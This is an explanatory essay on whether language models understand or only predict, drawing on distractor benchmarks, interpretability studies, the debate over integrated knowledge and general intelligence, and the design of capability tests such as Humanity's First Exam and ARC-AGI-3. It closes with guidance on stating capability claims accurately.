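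Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on puzzles that have a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 moves, but they follow a simple pattern in which one pair stays in the boat and fetches the others, a pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

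The impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures in the original study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. If so, its long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi were partly due to familiarity with that puzzle, and they are weaker evidence of a general ability to plan.

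### Explanations for the failures

Mirzadeh and colleagues take the failures on GSM-NoOp as a sign that understanding is missing. This fits the kiwi problem well, since nobody who pictures the fruit would subtract the small ones. Akimitsu argues more generally that adding irrelevant material separates answers that a model recalls from answers that it works out. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model recalled or worked out its answer to the original question. A model that recalled the answer to a familiar problem could still be right after the addition, while a model that was working the answer out could be misled by it.

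Evidence from inside a model favours a different explanation, that the model has the competence but applies it badly. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, processes a word problem in four stages. By layer 22 it has dropped details such as names, by layer 36 it has settled on the operations, by layer 40 it has filled in the numbers, and in the remaining layers it computes the answer.

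Researchers located the planning stage using pairs of questions that differed by one operation. They gave the model the longer question with a worked solution that left out the extra step, then replaced the model's internal activity at the end of that solution with activity from the shorter question. From about layer 36, the replacement made the model ready to give its answer as if no step were missing, so the activity at that point evidently contained a plan.

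Qu and Gomes then re-created GSM-NoOp and traced the failures to this planning stage. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, picked up the irrelevant clause. Some of them pushed the model towards the wrong plan, while others countered it. Strengthening the heads that countered it corrected 51% of the failures without further training. Disabling either group on questions that the model normally solved made its accuracy fall sharply, so both groups also help the model reach correct answers.

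This resembles the earlier case of models that could balance parentheses but whose unreliable mechanisms outweighed the reliable ones. In about half of the failures, the model already had what it needed to answer correctly. By Freeborn's criteria, it has a working model of the problem but does not always derive the answer from it. The other half may have a different cause, and the repair depended on researchers knowing which heads to strengthen.

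A model may also reasonably treat everything in a question as relevant. One GSM-NoOp question gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost if the buyers plan to donate some of each. The expected answer is $60, because a donation doesn't change the price. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. But people seldom add an "if" that changes nothing, so $39 is a defensible answer to an odd question.

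The assumption is a weaker excuse for other errors. In another question, Liam is buying school supplies, and prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291 now, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90, last year's price. If a false assumption were the only problem, examples should also correct it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by showing models eight solved questions, each containing an irrelevant statement that the correct solution did not use. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is evidence against the excuse for those two small models, though stronger ones might learn more from the examples.

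People make the same assumption. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. The question has no answer, so this isn't strictly a distractor test. But the children were probably following a rule that works for nearly every question a teacher sets, so such mistakes don't necessarily show a failure to understand arithmetic.

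Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Akimitsu reports human scores on their questions. A graduate student in economics would presumably lose some marks to the red herrings too, especially under time pressure. Without human scores, we can't estimate how often a system that understands the subject should pass, so a fall of 12.3 points is hard to interpret as evidence for or against understanding.

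## Integrated knowledge and general intelligence

The last step in the sceptical argument is that models lack general intelligence because their knowledge is patchy. Examples of patchy knowledge are easy to find. One small transformer added new numbers almost perfectly while reproducing nearly 2,000 false sums, and the taxi models had good maps but lost track of their position on long rides. But patchiness counts against general intelligence only if general intelligence requires integrated knowledge, meaning a few connected principles that serve many tasks. Whether it does is disputed, even among people who accept that the models' knowledge is patchy.

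### A ring made of flat pieces

According to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often grasp real regularities, but in pieces that work locally and are only loosely connected. The pieces also tend not to correspond to the quantities that describe the subject most simply.

One of Freeborn's examples is a network that learned the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Its training data were 262,144 points in a cube of space, each with the value of

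F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49.

This value is negative inside the ring, positive outside it and zero on its surface. The network received only these separate values and no information about the surface as a whole. Freeborn then extracted the surface where the trained network's output was zero. It was a single closed surface with exactly one hole, so the network had captured a global property from local data.

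It did so with flat pieces joined at the edges, much as a geodesic dome approximates a sphere. Two numbers in the formula set the ring's shape, 2 for the radius of the ring and 0.7 for the radius of the tube (0.49 is its square). The network has 4,481 parameters. Someone who knows the formula can widen the ring by changing the 2, but changing any single weight in the network probably wouldn't do the same.

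The flat pieces also become unreliable outside the cube, which extends 3.5 units from the centre in each direction. Ten units above the centre, F is 103.5. A network that continued in a straight line from the edge of the cube, starting with the right value and slope, would give about 61. It would correctly place the point outside the ring, but its value would be much too low.

The network may not understand even the hole, because Freeborn requires a system to derive the property itself. The network outputs only values of F, and a separate program builds the surface and works out the number of holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one passage and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network doesn't meet the requirement.

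Freeborn uses the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's idea of unity to explain what a patchwork lacks. The parts of a unified hypothesis support one another, so evidence for one part is also evidence for the rest. Newton's laws are unified, because observations of cannonballs support predictions about planets. Votsis calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if its parts are unconnected. A table of sums is monstrous, since a correct entry for 55 + 71 is no evidence that the entry for 56 + 71 is correct.

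Freeborn expects patchworks to be common because large networks can represent them easily and training often reaches them first. Once a patchwork has lowered the loss, prediction creates little pressure to replace it with something more unified.

Freeborn doesn't conclude that such systems lack general intelligence, and points out that much human understanding is piecemeal too. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. If piecemeal knowledge ruled out general intelligence, people would lack it too. But the physicist could afterwards calculate how the ball moves on the Moon. People often have a general principle to fall back on when a local skill fails, and the sceptic can reasonably ask whether machines do.

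### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding and describe a mechanism for each.

A model has conceptual understanding, the lowest level, when it connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached full strength only for that bridge. The pattern also affects what the model writes. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

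State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. A model stores this fact in weights that activate "San Francisco" when its pattern for the bridge is active. Other facts change, such as the positions of the pieces in a game of Othello. Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

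Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add modulo 113, the clock-like arithmetic in which 55 + 71 = 13. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

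The network had learned to turn numbers into angles on a circle with 113 steps. Moving 55 steps and then 71 makes 126, which is one full turn plus 13. To combine two angles, the network used standard identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

It then gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the input runs from 0 to 113. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, however, 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. A higher k separates neighbouring numbers but creates new peaks elsewhere, so the network added the scores from five values of k. Three are enough to show why this works. With k = 1, 7 and 28, the right answer scores 3, and its closest rivals, 29 and 110, score only 2.60.

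This procedure is unified in Votsis's sense, because the same few waves produce every answer. But predicting the training sums well was not enough to produce it. The network grokked only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions. The procedure formed before accuracy on new sums jumped, which happened as the penalty removed the memorised answers, so for a while the test score understated what the network had learned.

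Language models do ordinary addition less neatly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the sum at roughly 92, a second that found its last two digits, and a third that found its last digit. Together they gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel and vary greatly in quality.

The weaker mechanisms sometimes determine a model's output, as they did in the models that made mistakes in balancing parentheses. Researchers found a similar conflict in a model handling logical arguments, where one mechanism followed an argument's form and others responded to its content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, for example that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but think people are distinctive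 because they can override them and look for simpler, more unified explanations.

Evidence suggests that a model's shared and specialised parts are at least partly separable. Merullo and colleagues measured which weights mattered across many inputs and which mattered only in particular cases. Removing the specialised weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact. So a model with a mix of different parts can include some that serve many tasks.

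### Why generality might need more than a patchwork

Kristinn Thórisson, who proposed the four tests of understanding with Bieger, thinks that general intelligence needs much more connected knowledge. In *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural & Artificial* (2024), he argues that meaning depends on reliable causal models, which bring together a system's goals, predictions, plans and knowledge. *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* (2024), an article from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, reports that he also thinks a general AI must form hypotheses and test them by experiment.

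If a robot with a single causal model of friction learns that wet cups slip, it can also grip a wet hammer more tightly and slow down on a wet floor. A robot with a separate rule for each task has to learn about the hammer and the floor separately. Thórisson's own system, AERA, starts with a small amount of code from its designers and extends it as it learns. According to IIIM, it can transfer knowledge between tasks without outside help, for example when a robot arm has to grasp objects of different sizes. This is evidence that a unified design can transfer knowledge, but it doesn't establish that other designs can't.

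In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) argue that biological intelligence consists in predicting accurately enough to act in whatever context the organism is in. Accuracy combines trueness, which is how close the predictions are to the right value on average, and precision, which is how tightly they cluster. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has good trueness and poor precision.

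A general rule can have the same fault. A New Caledonian crow may have learned that a tool can get food out of a hole, but it still has to bend a particular wire to fit a particular hole. Poth and colleagues call filling in such details "re-concretisation", and argue that animals do it through constant contact with their surroundings. They say AI models generalise at the expense of detail. A language model trained on books about dance could describe the principles of salsa, but a ballet dancer learning salsa could also draw on a bodily sense of balance and timing.

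The example is persuasive for dancing, but the general claim is weaker. Poth and colleagues cite "mixture of experts" models, in which specialised parts handle different inputs, and take the need for this design as a sign that generalising reduces precision. But the design also saves computation, which may be reason enough to use it. And networks often keep a great deal of detail, including thousands of individual errors, and what they discard depends largely on what training rewards.

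Poth and colleagues also describe AI systems as inert once they have produced an output. This fits a model that answers one question, but not an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Their argument also doesn't support the sceptic's premise very well. If intelligence depends on getting the particulars right, a few general principles aren't enough, and a good deal of local knowledge is part of what makes a system intelligent.

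### General intelligence without unity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the premise. Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, they define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. On this view, general intelligence comes in degrees and has many dimensions, with no single capacity behind them.

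Their main argument is that nobody can combine the dimensions into one score without making arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in driving, while system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B scores higher, 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 60%, A scores higher, 73 to 68. More abilities and environments make the weights harder to choose.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which does some things far better than people and also makes mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who see optical illusions, and nobody treats those illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, an AI's high score on an IQ test is poor evidence of its ability outside that kind of test.

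This is a good argument against ranking all minds on one scale. It is less effective against the sceptic, who can accept the definition and still say that, in practice, only integrated knowledge makes such breadth possible. If a system has 1,000 skills and its tasks can require any three of them, there are about 166 million combinations, far too many to learn one by one. To handle combinations it has never met, the system has to reuse what it knows.

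But reuse is a weaker requirement than unity. The pieces of knowledge have to fit together when a task requires them, but they don't all have to follow from a few principles. Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 meets this requirement, since it combines several partial results that would also be useful for other sums. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is much more plausible if "integrated" means "reusable in new combinations", but a patchy system can also meet that requirement more easily.

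Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, complains more generally that sceptics often accept that a machine has performed well but deny that its performance is evidence of "real understanding". Gilestro replies that real understanding is a legitimate idea only if its presence or absence makes an independent difference to what we can observe or explain. A sceptic should therefore name a test that would change their mind, set the pass mark in advance, and apply the same standard to people and animals.

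Gilestro, who studies insect cognition, gives the example of bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, the observers rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away. Researchers took this as evidence that the bees had generalised instead of copying. It would be inconsistent to accept this kind of evidence from a brain of about a million neurons but not from a machine.

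The demand for integrated knowledge can meet Gilestro's standard, because integration has observable effects. If someone tells a chess program that knights now move differently, a program with integrated knowledge should change its openings, endgames and estimate of a knight's value, while one with a patchwork of knowledge might change only how it moves its knights. If a machine passed every such test, a sceptic who still denied that it understood would need to explain what was missing. One possible answer is consciousness, which Gilestro deliberately leaves aside.

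### Proofs nobody could have memorised

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which training fixes in place, from "fluid" understanding, the discovery of a new principle while working on a problem. In 2025 they thought language models were generally poor at fluid understanding, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 on the second version of the test. But by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

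Mathematics now provides stronger evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as the publication Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This fact governs how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

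The problem also illustrates the difference between predicting and understanding. Long before the proof, computers had checked trillions of these zeros and found every one on the line where the real part is 1/2. A program that always predicted "on the line" would have had a perfect record without containing any number theory. Checking more cases could not have settled the question, because there are infinitely many zeros.

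On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 by 20 grid, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known method finds the determinant in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications, so its proof has to cover every such method, including those nobody has thought of.

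Recall of known answers can't explain these results, because there were no known proofs to recall. The models had presumably learned a great deal of existing mathematics from their training text, but they had to combine it in new ways. An unconnected collection of local rules couldn't have produced the proofs either, since one false step can invalidate a whole proof. In mathematics, at least, these systems can reuse their knowledge in new combinations over very long arguments.

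The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An argument that works for the whole family must rest on something more general than properties specific to one function.

It is harder to say where this integrated knowledge lies. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even rare errors would add up over that length, but the checker exposes them so that a person or program can fix them.

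The achievement may therefore belong most naturally to the mathematician, model and checker together. Gilestro likewise makes the strongest claims about systems with tools, memory and feedback, and very few about a language model alone. This gives the sceptic only limited support, however, because human mathematicians also depend on colleagues, notes and software.

The length of the proof is also ambiguous evidence of integrated knowledge. A version that Rubinstein also checked has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Much of the first version may have been repetition or machine-generated detail, which would make it more like a patchwork than a compact theory. But human proofs often start out long too, and become simpler once people know what matters. A correct proof guarantees that the theorem is true, whatever the state of the knowledge inside the model that helped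 find it. To learn about that knowledge, researchers would have to look inside the model, as they did with the network that added on circles.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still get easy questions wrong, mostly because they misread images. A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly read a simple picture, because the two abilities usually go together in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view predicts that they need not go together in machines. The errors are good evidence that mathematical ability doesn't guarantee reliable perception, but they don't make the proofs less of an achievement.

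The sceptic's last step therefore does not hold in general. A system can have patchy knowledge overall and still connect what it knows about one subject well enough to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But the proofs are little evidence of how well the system would handle an unfamiliar patient, a damaged bridge or a legal dispute.

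## Designing capability tests that separate understanding from prediction

A test of how well a system would handle an unfamiliar patient or a damaged bridge should be one that a system with understanding is likely to pass and a system without it is likely to fail. A pass then has a high likelihood ratio in favor of understanding. The designer therefore has to prevent systems from getting the right answer without understanding, while avoiding difficulties unrelated to the subject.

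### Seven designs compared

Researchers have used seven main designs, and each closes off some routes while leaving others open.

| Design | What it helps rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that the tester keeps private | Memorised answers | New questions can contain the old shortcuts, or closely resemble material the developers trained on |
| Two versions of a question with one change | Answers that depend on wording or irrelevant details | The change may not be as harmless as the tester thinks |
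| Questions with needed information removed | The assumption that a high score requires that information | A model may be able to use a shortcut without depending on it |
| New tasks in the same subject | Rules that work only for the original task | Extra training for the new task can teach the answer or damage what the model knew |
| Repeated tries | Lucky guesses | A system can give the same wrong answer every time |
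| Reading internal activity | The claim that the information is missing | The network may carry the information without using it |
| Editing internal activity | The possibility that the network ignores the information | The edit may change more than intended, or create a state that never occurs in normal use |

Private questions protect against the simplest kind of contamination, in which the test questions end up in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a subtler kind that affected the foundation's earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model is familiar with the kind of puzzle in the private set, even though it has never seen those exact puzzles.

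The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

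Models can also use shortcuts on tests for contamination. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each benchmark question and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with paired sentences, the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy it. The model gave the exact word 43–70% of the time on these tasks, which could be mistaken for memorisation. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the question, the figure fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark's figure was much higher than the others.

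Removing information can also make a model look more dependent on it than it is. When nouns were removed from the MNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Judged by its raw answers, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference by subtracting each answer's average score across all the questions, and the figure rose to 49%. The model's preference for one answer therefore accounted for a good part of the apparent loss, though more than half of the loss remained after the correction.

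Repeated tries are informative only if the tester also checks whether the answers are right. In the economics exam, Akimitsu scored how consistently a model answered over five tries, with 1 meaning that it never changed its answer. When the prompts asked for an explanation, adding the red herring lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% but lowered consistency only from 0.878 to 0.869.

Because the designs have different weaknesses, they work better in combination. Akimitsu's design combines answers that a grader can verify, a change that leaves the problem intact, and questions that stay private while the test's design is public. A pass on such a test is hard to explain by memorised answers or by sensitivity to irrelevant details. A model could still pass by using a shortcut that still works after the change. Looking inside the model can help detect this, but it requires access to the model's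 weights, which outside researchers don't have for most of the leading models.

### The ceiling and the floor

Most benchmarks report something close to a system's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once in several tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the floor, which is what a system does every time, with questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

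The researchers discarded any question that several leading models all answered correctly every time. They wrote variants of each remaining question by changing details such as names or layout, then asked four people to solve the original. They then removed ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved, which left 136 groups of four related questions, or 544 in all.

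Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its score for four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. For the strictest measure, the researchers multiplied this figure across the four questions in a group, so a model needs 16 right answers out of 16.

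| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. A system that errs at random on 3% of its answers would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. A system that always fails the same 3% of questions, scattered at random over the groups, would get 89% of the groups right (0.97⁴). The models' 86% is much closer to this second figure, so their errors must cluster on particular questions.

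GPT-6.2 Astra failed all four tries on about 2.1% of questions and at least one try on about 2.5%, so nearly all its errors were on questions it never got right. For GPT-6.2 Sol the figures were 1.6% and 4.2%, so it answered most of the questions it missed correctly on at least one other try. Asking Sol several times and taking the most common answer would probably remove many of its errors, but it would do little for Astra. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure to questions that a model never got right and half to questions where its answers varied.

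A fixed gap does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the skill. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a group of questions, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three on every try. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Something about that variant was hard for models. It may have been hard for people too, but this is unknown because the human volunteers attempted only the original questions.

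Most of the errors came from misreading images. A language model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73% of them to this, and a second model attributed 72%. Extra reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its strictest score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still understand counting. To check, a tester could pair each picture with a written description and compare the model's scores on the two.

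Some other errors, 8% of the total, are more informative. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. We would expect such errors from a system that recalls an answer when it should work one out.

It is harder to say what score a system with understanding should get. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set. That is lower than the best models' scores on the whole set, even though the researchers had discarded the questions that people found hardest. The people tested had no calculators and made careless mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly, so nobody knows the real figure. Failing the strictest measure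 is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks understanding.

People and models differ more clearly in which kinds of questions they get wrong than in how many. Models did worst on the vision questions, where people did best, and people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This supports the warning by Mancoridis and colleagues that exams built around human mistakes can miss a model's weaknesses. The benchmark has the opposite bias because it uses questions that earlier models got wrong, so its error rates are not estimates of how often models err in everyday use.

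### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of a game it has never seen. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The design tries to prevent high scores that don't reflect understanding. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, so general knowledge is of little use. The designers also check that a million random moves do not beat any level after the first. To test whether two games are different enough, they look for a single program that solves both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one exists, the compression suggests that the games share rules and are probably too similar. Only 25 of the 135 games are public,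 and the private ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level as

score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the player's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among first-time human players who completed the level. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing. Thinking is free, however, because only moves in the game count.

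Later levels carry more weight, and a cap stops fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first four at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. A score of 100% means that a system finished every level and was, on the whole, as efficient as the typical successful human player, not that it played perfectly.

Most people don't score 100% either. The foundation calls the games fully solvable by humans because at least two of ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

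In March 2026, every frontier model that the foundation tested scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

### The model and its setup

The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what information it retains from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

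| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

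ARC Prize has good reason to want a plain harness, because a clever one can raise scores through its designers' intelligence instead of the model's. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and when ARC Prize tried them on other games, the results varied widely. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The high score on the first game reflected the match between harness and game more than the model's ability to learn.

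The provider adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for these games. It can help a model remember what it has worked out, but it cannot supply the rules. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly, even if they could understand the game. The adapted score is therefore better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn the rules, while the standard score is better evidence of how well it performs when it has to choose what to write down. A buyer might care about either ability.

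Each score depends on both the model and the harness, so a tester has to change one at a time to separate their effects. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness. On the standard harness, changing the model raised the score by about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapter added about 37 more. TNW also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort. This suggests that access to its earlier work mattered more than long deliberation before each move.

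The adapted score has also reached the test's ceiling. Between September and November it could rise by only 0.1 points, while the standard score rose by 7.6. The adapted score will be of little use for comparing future models unless the games become harder.

At the other extreme, people design systems for the benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agents tested guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score is evidence about the whole system and should not be attributed to the open model.

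Researchers also disagree about what holds weaker systems back. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*, implies that a low score may reflect trouble seeing the game, much as in Humanity's First Exam. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the existing format once it had the right strategy. That argument is convincing for that game but may not extend to others.

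The way GPT-6 Astra played provides evidence about its understanding that a score cannot. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. These notes look very much like a world model written in text. A tester could check whether the model relies on them by changing one rule and seeing whether its next moves change, much as researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

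The sceptic Gary Marcus was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that it is vindicating to see a model build symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade, but that the key question is how robust the ability is. The benchmark shows how robust it is on new games of the same general kind, but provides much less evidence about open-ended problems, where a system cannot try an action, see the result at once and know when it has won.

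### How to word a capability claim

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The figure is correct, but the sentence omits what the model had to do and that it scored 62.7% with a different harness. A more useful version would be: "On unpublished turn-based puzzle games it had not seen before, GPT-6 Astra was about as efficient as a typical successful human player when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes."

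A claim about a model's capability should state the range of cases it covers. "Detects pneumonia" is too broad for a network tested only at the two hospitals that supplied its training data. The claim should also state which changes lowered performance and which did not, such as a new hospital, a reworded question or an irrelevant remark. If the tester tried only one setup, the claim should describe it.

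Finally, the claim should specify how reliable the system is. A system that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent cases without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. These cases need to be drawn from the whole range that the claim covers, because asking one question 3,000 times would only establish reliability on that question.

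For GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam, a suitable claim might be: "On 544 short questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, it was right 97.8% of the time without tools. In 92.4% of cases, it got all four versions of a question right on all four tries. Most of its errors recurred on the same questions."

A doctor with a puzzling patient needs to know more about a model than that it scored 95% on a diagnosis benchmark. It would help to know how often the model was right about rare diseases and about patients from other hospitals, whether irrelevant details in the notes changed its diagnosis, and whether it gave the same answer when asked again.
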